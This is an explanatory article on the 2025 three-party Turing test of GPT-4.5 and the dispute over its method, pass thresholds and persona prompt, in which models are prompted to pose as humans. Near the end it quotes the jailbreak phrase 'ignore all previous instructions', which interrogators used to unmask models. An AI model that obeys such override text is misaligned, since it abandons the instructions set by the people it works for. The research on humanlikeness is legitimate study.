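# Did GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test in 2025? The dispute over method

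## The imitation game and the 2025 experiment

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a way of judging a machine by its conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another human, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if people cannot reliably tell. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that GPT-4.5 had passed. GPT-4.5 is a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to produce more) made by OpenAI. With instructions to play a young and introverted character, it talked for up to five minutes with people who were also talking to a real human, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

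In May 2026, Jones and Bergen (2026) repeated the claim in a peer-reviewed PNAS paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and added a longer experiment. The claim had already drawn objections. Soon after the first version appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, called the paper not entirely convincing and credited the researcher Toby Ord with spotting weaknesses in its details. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, go further and hold that no study claiming a pass has followed Turing's instructions precisely. The objections concern how the researchers ran the test and what score should count as a pass, so the details of the experiment matter more than the headline figure.

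### Two forms of the test

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and must decide which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. At one point he called the hidden players "witnesses", a term researchers still use.

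Most recent experiments replace the man and the woman with a machine and a human, each trying to convince the interrogator that they are the human. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions both witnesses at the same time and must say which is which. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time, so the chance level is 50%.

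In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and judges whether it is human or machine. Turing also described a game of this kind in a 1952 radio discussion, with a jury in place of the single interrogator, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in her entry for OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. The format is popular partly because the experimenter does not need a second human online for every game.

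### The earlier two-party studies

Jones and Bergen (2023) started with the two-party form in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. They recruited players through social media to a public website and analysed 4,730 games. They wrote many different prompts for GPT-4 (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), and its results varied widely depending on the prompt. Interrogators judged the weakest GPT-4 version human in 6% of games, though it played only 18, and the best in 49.7% of 855 games. They judged real people human in 66% of games.

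Jones and Bergen (2024) next ran a controlled study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds paid participants for research, and each person played one five-minute round. GPT-4 received a lightly edited copy of the best prompt from the year before. Interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, which is not statistically different from 50%, and Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass of the two-party test. The final version, published under the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with undergraduates and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time and actual humans 71% of the time.

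In the same study, interrogators judged real humans to be human 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4. They could not identify GPT-4 as a machine at a rate better than chance, but as a group they did respond to it differently from a person. A score near 50% in a two-party test can therefore occur despite a real gap between the machine and humans. In a three-party test, the interrogator chooses which of the two is human, so their win rates must add up to 100%. A machine that scores 50% was judged human as often as the people it played against.

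Jones and Bergen give two further reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine. First, the interrogator can compare the machine's answer with a real person's answer to the same question, whereas an interrogator with a single witness can only compare it with a general idea of how people talk. Second, the three-party test stops guessing habits from affecting the score. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator may call every witness human and a suspicious one may call every witness a machine, and either habit shifts the machine's score without the interrogator having detected anything. Turing worried about the second habit in 1952, when he suggested that jurors might keep answering "machine" to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Interrogators in the three-party test know that exactly one witness is human, so they can't give both witnesses the same label.

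In their 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen defended the two-party form because it removes the third player's effect on the result. In a three-party game, the machine may win only because the human witness happens to be curt or odd. Temtsin and colleagues consider the three-party game more rigorous, but point out that splitting five minutes between two conversations leaves less time for each witness than the two-party version does.

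### How the five-minute studies worked

Jones and Bergen ran the same experiment twice. The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, with a mean age of about 21, who took part for course credit. The second, meant as a replication, was 158 Prolific workers with a mean age of about 39. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order, so the human witnesses were ordinary participants from the same pool as the interrogators. Nobody learned after a round whether the verdict had been right.

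The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one witness on each side, and opened both conversations. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and each player could send only one at a time. Because a language model can produce a reply far faster than a person can type one, the software delayed the machine's messages, waiting longer when the reply or the message it answered was longer. In the 2023 study, the delay was one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character, plus a small random amount, so a 20-character reply took between seven and eight seconds. After five minutes, or earlier if they pressed a button, the interrogator had to choose one witness as the human, rate their confidence and give a reason.

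After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had 8 messages. That count is best read as messages per conversation with each witness, about four from the interrogator and four from the witness. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) also read it this way in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. A typical verdict thus rested on about four replies from the machine and four from the human.

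The machine witnesses were six systems built from four programs. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, each played in two versions, one with a persona prompt and one with a no-persona prompt. GPT-4o played only with the no-persona prompt. The sixth system was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that builds its replies from hand-written rules.

The no-persona prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the instructions that the human players had read, a description of the interface, news from after the model's training data ended, and facts that the human players could be expected to know, such as the rate of pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses on campus. The persona prompt contained all of this and also told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture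 and uses slang.

The experiment included ELIZA as a manipulation check, a condition that shows whether an experiment can detect a difference when there is one. If interrogators could not tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean little.

Over four rounds, each interrogator was due to face GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of the two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o, so the two persona systems played roughly twice as many games as the others. Jones and Bergen had chosen these two systems because they did best in an exploratory study of seven language models and five prompts.

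### The win rates

The counts below come from Jones and Bergen, and the last column adds the two groups together. Each cell gives the number of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, out of all the games it played.

| Machine witness | Prolific workers | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
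| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no-persona prompt | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, no-persona prompt | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no-persona prompt | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

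The top row covers 147 games in which a Prolific worker questioned GPT-4.5, playing its character, and another Prolific worker. The interrogator judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 111 of them (75.5%) and correctly chose the person in the other 36 (24.5%), well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The undergraduates were right in 33 of 107 games, so GPT-4.5 won 74. Across both groups, it won 185 of 254 games, which is the 73% reported in headlines.

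GPT-4.5 with the persona was the only system to score above 50% in both groups, by margins too large to attribute to chance. LLaMa with the same persona scored above 50% among the Prolific workers and slightly below it among the undergraduates, so its pooled 56% averages two rather different results. Without the persona, both models scored below 50% in both groups.

Every system did worse against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. This is a guess, since the two groups also differed in age and in what they received for taking part.

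GPT-4o's result in the bottom row is a baseline for the other systems and a poor guide to what it could do, because it played without a persona in this experiment. It came last, level with a sixty-year-old chatbot. In the two-party undergraduate study, where it had a persona, interrogators judged it human 77% of the time.

### What Jones and Bergen claimed

The March 2025 preprint covered only the two five-minute studies. Jones and Bergen presented its results as the first experimental evidence of a machine passing the three-party test in its standard form. They limited the claim to models playing the persona, because neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably without it.

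The 2026 abstract in PNAS now covers three systems because an added 15-minute study used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Its claims are more guarded, since the systems reach 50% only "when suitably prompted" and the conclusion is that current AI can imitate people "in short interactions". Jones and Bergen also interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Later in the paper, they write more boldly that the models pass the "original" three-party test, though they grant that Turing was vague about how to run it.

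Their university, UC San Diego, was less careful and billed the study in its announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, as the first to test language models rigorously with Turing's own method. But Temtsin and colleagues had posted a three-party trial of GPT-4-Turbo in January 2025, two months before the preprint, and the PNAS paper cites it.

### The points in dispute

Several objections concern how the experiment was run. Rahimov and colleagues object that the conversations were short, that participants played repeated rounds and kept switching between asking and answering questions, and that nobody earned a bonus for a correct verdict. They also think the setup must be flawed because interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person in nearly a quarter of its games. Temtsin and colleagues reject the fixed time limit and the 50% threshold for passing. They add that nobody controls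 participants' surroundings in an online experiment. Marcus doubts that a machine able to fool ordinary people could also fool trained judges.

The persona is also disputed. Temtsin and colleagues liken the childish character in the earlier GPT-4 prompt to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and whose promoters announced a pass in 2014. They argue that such a character may lead judges to forgive many flaws. Jones and Bergen themselves raise a problem with the 73% result: if passing means that people cannot tell the machine from a human, a machine they pick as the human far more often than the actual human has arguably failed.

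## What counts as passing: Turing's forecast, the 50% line and ELIZA

Turing never set a numerical pass mark. In his 1950 paper, he imagined several interrogators playing the game and someone compiling statistics on how often they were right, but he wrote only of machines that would "do well" or play "satisfactorily". Some researchers take a pass mark of 30% from a forecast in the same paper, while Jones and Bergen use the 50% chance level. The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks Turing did give a rule, though not a number, in the question that introduces the game. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt is well above both percentages. The choice of threshold matters more for weaker systems, and it determines how close the 1960s chatbot ELIZA comes to passing.

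### The forecast and the five minutes

Turing presented the forecast as one of his "own beliefs". He thought that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would not have "more than 70 per cent. chance" of telling the two witnesses apart after five minutes. The machine would therefore win at least 30% of the time. Some versions of GPT-4 reached that figure when Jones and Bergen tested them in 2023, two decades later than Turing had predicted, and the model was several orders of magnitude larger than he had expected.

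Scholars disagree about the five minutes as much as about the 70%. Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as the length Turing suggested for the test, and note that later researchers made it a convention. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, reads it as a maximum. On this view, the interrogator should in principle continue until ready to decide, and a time limit is a practical concession. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, hold that Turing set no duration and that the five-minute limit is a misinterpretation. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, adds that Turing did not say there had to be a limit, or how many games to play before judging the machine.

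Turing's text supports Temtsin and colleagues, because his description of the rules contains no time limit and the five minutes is a condition of the forecast. But the forecast is about the imitation game, so he evidently thought that five minutes of play could reveal something about a machine's progress. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing would not have called such a result a pass, because the forecast concerns "a test much simpler than the Test".

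In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing described the version with a jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines". This supports Jones and Bergen's use of undergraduates and Prolific workers, and means that Marcus's doubt about trained judges concerns a harder test than the one Turing had in mind. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, also quotes him as allowing the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Even so, he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

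That last remark is the best evidence against a 30% pass mark. If Turing expected machines to reach 30% by about 2000 but not to pass until 2052 at the earliest, he can't have thought that reaching 30% in five minutes was passing. The argument is strong but not conclusive, since the two statements concern different versions of the game and he may have become more cautious in between. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), the published discussion, is also vague about the pass mark. It requires the machine to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, which could be less than half.

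### Eugene Goostman and the 30% line

The 30% line became famous in June 2014, when Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a competition at the Royal Society in London. Ten of 30 interrogators (33%) thought Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, was human. Because this was more than 30%, the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

Copeland replied in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that those who declared a pass had mistaken Turing's prediction for a definition of success. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same objection in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*. Shieber pointed out that the interrogators had identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with passing a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human.

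Giunti raised a different objection: interrogators spoke to two witnesses at once but could judge both to be human or both to be machines. Goostman could therefore count as human without being chosen over the other witness, so its 33% is not a win rate in a three-party test. The organisers also had a generous standard for fooling an interrogator. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah describe interrogators as fooled when they "could not say for certain" which witness was which.

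Even if 30% were the right line, a result of ten out of 30 doesn't show that Goostman crossed it, because the sample is too small. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from about 19% to 51%.

The conversations were also short. A colleague of Shieber's who served as an interrogator estimated that interrogators had only four or five rounds of chat with each witness. The typical game in Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies was about the same length, so if brevity counts against the Goostman result, it counts against theirs too. Their evidence is stronger because of the higher score, the forced choice between witnesses and the much larger number of games.

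Jones and Bergen do not rely on the 30% line. In their 2024 paper, they wrote that it "seems arbitrary" and doubted that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They preferred 50%, because at that score interrogators do no better than chance.

### The man who imitates a woman

Copeland's alternative comes from the start of the 1950 paper. After describing a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's place. In an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Copeland argues that the first game is part of the scoring, though many readers treat it as a mere preliminary. On his reading, researchers should run both games, and the machine passes if interrogators are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man.

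Under this rule, the pass mark depends on how well men imitate women. If interrogators caught the man 70% of the time, a machine would need to win only 30% of its games, but it would need 50% if the man fooled them half the time. This rule follows Turing's wording most closely, since it is based on a question he asked, but it requires a second experiment that Jones and Bergen did not run. Temtsin and colleagues ran both games, found that interrogators did no better than chance at telling the man from the woman, and concluded that 50% could serve as a simpler substitute.

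### Why 50% is the point of equality

Giunti also gives an argument for 50% that doesn't depend on what Turing meant. He starts from what he calls an absolute criterion, that interrogators must mistake the machine for a human at least as often as they correctly identify the human. In a three-party test, if the machine's probability of winning is *w*, the person's is 1 − *w*. The machine therefore meets the criterion when *w* ≥ 1 − *w*, which means *w* ≥ 1/2.

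The two-party test has no such fixed threshold, so the machine must match the score real people get. In 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which Jones and Bergen counted as a pass. GPT-4 would fail Giunti's criterion, though, because interrogators judged real people human more often.

Giunti also proposes a relative criterion, dividing the machine's score by the score it needs for equality. Turing's 30% becomes 30/50, or 0.6, which Giunti takes to indicate a sufficient "degree of humanness". The ratio is useful for ranking machines, but it does little to justify the 30% line because Giunti gives no independent reason why 0.6 should be enough.

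Giunti defines passing by the underlying probability, which a researcher can only estimate from a limited number of games. He notes that GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups and that, if others confirm the result, it will be the first experimental demonstration of a pass by the absolute criterion.

### Both lines applied to the 2025 results

The table below compares the pooled results of the two five-minute studies with the 30% and 50% lines. The counts come from Jones and Bergen, and the rest is calculated from their published table. The intervals use the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions. They treat all games as independent, but the same interrogators played several, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

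| Machine witness | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Above 30%? | Above 50%? | Win rate ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | 67.1–77.9% | Yes | Yes | 1.46 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | 50.0–62.3% | Yes | Yes | 1.13 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no-persona prompt | 47 of 123 | 38.2% | 30.1–47.0% | Yes | No | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.5, no-persona prompt | 50 of 141 | 35.5% | 28.0–43.6% | Yes | No | 0.71 |
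| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 23.3% | 16.9–31.2% | No | No | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, no-persona prompt | 27 of 125 | 21.6% | 15.3–29.6% | No | No | 0.43 |

Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 50 times out of 141. It needed 43 wins to exceed 30% and 71 to exceed 50%. It would therefore pass on the 30% line, even though interrogators correctly identified it as a machine nearly two times in three. The confidence interval for its win rate extends below 30%, so even that pass is uncertain.

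ELIZA scored below both the 50% and 30% lines, but not far below 30%. Among the Prolific workers, it won 20 of 73 games (27%, with an interval from 18% to 39%), and two more wins would have put it above 30%. Shieber said in 2014 that one could argue ELIZA had fulfilled Turing's forecast about 35 years early. A pass mark that a 1960s program can nearly reach is too low to show that people can't tell a machine from a human.

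### The problem of proving no difference

Jones and Bergen raised a weakness of the 50% line in 2023. A machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a human, so the researcher has to show that there is no difference, which statisticians call a null result. This is hard to establish because a poor experiment can produce the same result. Every machine would score about 50% if the interrogators chose at random, and researchers who ran too few games could miss a real difference.

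In their main test, Jones and Bergen checked whether each machine's win rate was significantly below 50%. Among the Prolific workers, neither model without a persona had a rate that low. GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games, and the probability of a score at least that low from random guessing was 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With only 76 games, a machine needed just 31 wins (41%) to keep that probability above the cutoff and count as indistinguishable from a human. But the undergraduates did significantly better than chance against both models.

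ELIZA served as the manipulation check and scored significantly below 50% in both groups. Jones and Bergen conclude that the design was sensitive enough to detect differences between humans and machines "in principle".

This rules out the possibility that everyone was guessing, but some people may have been. If attentive interrogators always caught ELIZA and the rest guessed at random, ELIZA's 23% would mean that about 47% of the verdicts in its games were guesses. With that much guessing, a machine that attentive interrogators picked as the human only 40% of the time would score about 45%, and a few dozen games would not reliably separate 45% from 50%. The assumption is extreme, so 47% is an upper limit on guessing rather than an estimate. Still, ELIZA scored about 27 percentage points below chance, and detecting a gap that large does not show that the experiment could detect one of five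 or ten points.

GPT-4o is a more informative check in one respect, because it writes fluently. The Prolific workers still caught it in 75% of games and the undergraduates in 83%, so interrogators could recognise at least one modern language model as well as a crude chatbot. But the gap in scores was again large, so GPT-4o's result doesn't show how well the experiment would detect a small one.

The problem largely disappears for GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which is a positive finding rather than a null result. Random guessing pulls scores towards 50%, so inattentive interrogators would have lowered its 73% score.

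LLaMa with the persona, by contrast, won 49 of 108 games against the undergraduates, with an interval from 36% to 55%, so its pass in that group depends on a null result. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.08, although their test statistic corresponds to about 0.17. Neither value is significant, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the undergraduates were unable to tell LLaMa from a person.

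### Were the interrogators gullible?

ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist by picking out keywords, turning the user's statements into questions with the pronouns swapped, and falling back on stock phrases. Surprisingly, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 without a persona did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. LLaMa without a persona beat it only among the Prolific workers, while both systems with a persona beat it easily in both groups. ELIZA had also outscored GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4 in the 2023 two-party study.

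"Not significantly better" is another null result, so the comparison between GPT-4.5 and ELIZA needs some care. With the two groups pooled, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 35.5% of its games and ELIZA won 23.3%. A simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. Jones and Bergen did not plan this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat more convincing than ELIZA even without a persona. GPT-4o shows no sign of an advantage over ELIZA.

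Rahimov and colleagues take ELIZA's wins as a sign that the setup was flawed. Jones and Bergen looked at why interrogators had chosen ELIZA, and many said that it did not behave as they expected an AI to behave. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude," and another thought the witness was sarcastic. Jones and Bergen also accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive. People tend to see human qualities in simple programs, a habit known as the ELIZA effect.

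These interrogators noticed that ELIZA was odd, but they expected an AI to be polite and helpful, as today's chatbots usually are, so they took its evasive or irritating replies as signs of a person. This may also help explain why GPT-4o did no better, since it was the kind of assistant they had in mind. It is uncertain whether this explains all of ELIZA's wins, because interrogators who were only guessing were also asked for a reason. But it makes simple credulity less likely to be the main cause.

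In the five-minute studies, interrogators were less accurate against ELIZA in games that lasted longer. The most likely reason is that interrogators who recognised ELIZA at once could end the game early, so the longer games were those in which the interrogator was unsure.

How sceptical an interrogator should be depends partly on which test is being run. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes "credulous" judges, ordinary people who chat and notice no difference, from "incredulous" ones, AI experts who probe for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen's interrogators fell between the two, because they were ordinary people who knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine. That is close to what Turing asked for, so a test can follow his wishes and still use people who are fairly easy to fool.

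Even very trusting interrogators would not explain GPT-4.5's score, however, because a three-party test makes them reject one of the two witnesses. To score 73%, GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than its human opponent in that share of games.

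## The persona prompt and the questions interrogators asked

GPT-4.5 won most of its games only when it played a character that Jones and Bergen had written. They instructed the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who liked games and internet culture, used some slang and had limited knowledge. It was to keep most replies under five words and use no full stops. The prompts with and without the persona supplied much the same recent news and local facts, so the two versions of GPT-4.5 differed mainly in character and typing style.

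### How the researchers chose the prompt

In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones described how his team developed the prompt. They tried a large number of versions, and a key challenge was getting the model "to not do stuff that ChatGPT does". They wanted it to write in sentence fragments, because people rarely text in complete sentences. Spelling mistakes were harder to get right. When told to make them, the model put one in every word, and they did not look like typing errors.

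Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it did best in their exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. Picking a winner this way can exaggerate how good it is. If 35 combinations of model and prompt each had a true win rate of 50% and played 20 games, the top scorer would probably win a little over 70% by luck.

The main experiment deals with this problem because its win rates come from new games, with hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, so the 73% is not a lucky score carried over from the exploratory study. But the prompt was unusually good, and the experiment does not show how well a typical one would do. Jones and Bergen accept that they do not know how much their results depend on this prompt.

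Some press coverage described the wrong persona prompt. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes instructions to misspell words and type mostly in lowercase, which appear to come from the older prompt written for GPT-4.

### How much difference it made

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. The software assigned the systems to games at random, so the prompt probably caused the gap. The gap was large in both groups, although GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its games among the Prolific workers, compared with 28% among the undergraduates.

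The undergraduates seem to have been better at identifying GPT-4.5 as a machine when it was not given a persona. However, the difference between 42% and 28% is uncertain because it comes from only 141 games, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The comparison does not show which instruction mattered, because the prompt combined short replies, slang, missing full stops and limited knowledge, and any one of them could account for most of the difference. The character did at least as well among the Prolific workers as among the undergraduates, although the workers were nearly twice as old on average. This fits poorly with the explanation that the character succeeded by blending in with the other participants, since a 19-year-old gamer would blend in best among undergraduates.

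### Who did the work?

Marcus objects that the model "had to be coached" to do well and that its success still depends largely on tricks. He compares it to the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose childish and evasive replies hid how little it could do. He also writes that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA, which is true only of GPT-4o.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some programming or instruction. They add that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it was an AI. The second point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because GPT-4.5 did badly even with the no-persona prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human.

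Jones and Bergen concede that even very capable models cannot easily infer what will make them seem human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's announcement that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

Their first point is stronger. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing asked whether a computer with "an appropriate programme" could play the game satisfactorily, so he expected people to prepare the machine. On that view, the test subject was GPT-4.5 together with its prompt, and using the prompt does not disqualify it.

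The model also contributed a great deal. Jones and Bergen gave the same character to LLaMa, which won 56% of its games, 17 percentage points less than GPT-4.5. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison with Goostman is also limited, because Goostman's replies were largely canned, while GPT-4.5 had to produce its own answers to questions that Jones and Bergen had not seen when they wrote the prompt.

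Jones and Bergen also argue that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and that this would not change the conclusion. They cite *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), which aims to make models more humanlike through training. Hasan and colleagues gave a language model pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment, asked it which witness was human and why, and reduced its reasons to 32 traits. This suggests that no one has to invent the character by hand. But the traits still came from conversations with real people, so the model would get its guidance in another form rather than work out for itself how to seem human.

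### A character that gives little away

The quiet teenager persona also gave the interrogator little to examine. If GPT-4.5 kept to its instructions, its four or so replies in a typical game came to about 20 words. Short answers leave little room for mistakes, and few interrogators would expect a bored-sounding 19-year-old to explain chess openings. According to The Decoder, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who assesses AI risks, similarly concluded that the bar for seeming human was probably lower than most people expected.

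Jones and Bergen come closest to replying in their argument about the three-party format, which they reworded between versions. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote that to pass, a machine must seem more human than each real person it is compared with. This was too strong, since a machine can pass while losing half its games. In the 2026 version, they wrote that it must appear "more human than half of the real people". In both versions, they conclude that models cannot succeed through superficial tricks alone.

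The conclusion does not follow even from the corrected premise. If interrogators choose between witnesses mainly by how they type, a machine with a carefully chosen typing style can beat many people who gave no thought to theirs. Direct comparison with a person makes such tricks harder, but the win rate alone doesn't show whether they were enough, because that depends on what interrogators were paying attention to.

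### Uncoached human opponents

The human witnesses received the rules of the game but no character to play and no advice on style. They also got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to improve. GPT-4.5 had a prompt that researchers had selected for its results. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and suggest that people might have matched the model's score if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

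But leaving the humans uncoached is consistent with Turing's description, since he thought the woman in his original game would probably do best by giving truthful answers. The lack of coaching is therefore a poor reason to reject the pass. It does mean that the 73% doesn't measure how humanlike GPT-4.5 is, because the model was prompted to play a persona while the people were mostly being themselves.

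### Critics of the test itself

Several well-known critics quoted in coverage of the result were not discussing this experiment. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote that the test reflects human assumptions more than real intelligence. She wrote this in a 2024 essay in *Science*, published before the study.

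Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports on an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said there that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. The speakers wanted to retire the test and did not examine how Jones and Bergen had run their test. Marcus, who also spoke, conceded that language models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test", a softer position than he had taken that spring. PNAS does not appear to have published a letter replying to the 2026 paper.

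### More human than the humans

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were right 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. They therefore noticed some difference between the two witnesses but took it as a sign that the machine was the person.

Whether this counts as passing depends on what the test requires. If the machine must be indistinguishable from a person, GPT-4.5 failed, and LLaMa came closer at 56%. If interrogators need only be unable to pick out the human reliably, GPT-4.5 passed easily. Turing's wording favours the second reading, because he asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly, and causing more errors than expected is not a failure on that measure.

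Jones and Bergen explain the score by saying that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly. Interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AI behave. A machine can therefore beat a real person by seeming closer to their idea of a person or further from their idea of an AI. The persona may have helped GPT-4.5 do both, since few people in 2025 expected a chatbot to be terse and uninterested.

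Other experiments fit this account. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, people read transcripts of Turing tests but could not ask questions themselves. They were wrong more often than right overall, and they judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did the real people. Language models acting as judges made the same mistake.

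*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the cues. Its researchers used differences between human and AI language to predict which one interrogators would choose, and succeeded for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Interrogators were therefore responding fairly consistently to features of the text. The study didn't include GPT-4.5, so it doesn't identify which features helped that model.

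Jones and Bergen also deny that a machine fails the test by beating humans. They argue that people differ in how human they seem to strangers, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win. A machine at the high end of that range would behave like an unusually convincing person. This is plausible, but they did not run games with two human witnesses, so nobody knows how often a convincing person would win. If some people beat randomly chosen opponents about 73% of the time, GPT-4.5's score would be within the human range.

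Jones and Bergen's account also implies that GPT-4.5's score could change even if the model stayed the same. Each interrogator was due to meet the character twice, once played by GPT-4.5 and once by LLaMa, but never found out that it was a machine. People who knew this might start to treat short, slangy replies as a sign of AI. The 73% score therefore depends partly on what people expected of AI at the time, and Jones and Bergen say those expectations may change quickly.

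### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the strategies interrogators used. One game could involve several strategies, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Social and emotional questions, such as opinions, humour and feelings | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
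| Checking awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Knowledge and reasoning, including current events | 12% |

The paper's results section gives the last figure, 12%, as a share of games, but its discussion gives it as a share of participants. The share of games is more likely to be right, because the researchers classified strategies by game. Each interrogator played several games, so more than 12% of interrogators may have asked such a question at least once.

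Interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts (27% of cases), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many reported only a gut feeling. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that 35% of the reasons in the 2023 two-party study concerned style, but warns that such reports suggest what influenced a judge without establishing it. People may choose on instinct and find a reason afterwards.

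These figures lend some support to the complaint about tricks, because the persona prompt consisted largely of instructions about style, and interrogators most often said they had judged by style.

### Which approaches went with correct verdicts

Interrogators were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. A typical jailbreak was "ignore all previous instructions". Both approaches were fairly rare. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such experiences because people have written so much about them.

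Interrogators tended to be correct when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions or a witness's lack of knowledge. One correctly identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something the interrogator thought any AI should know. Showing too much knowledge can therefore expose a language model, which may be why limited knowledge was a useful part of the persona.

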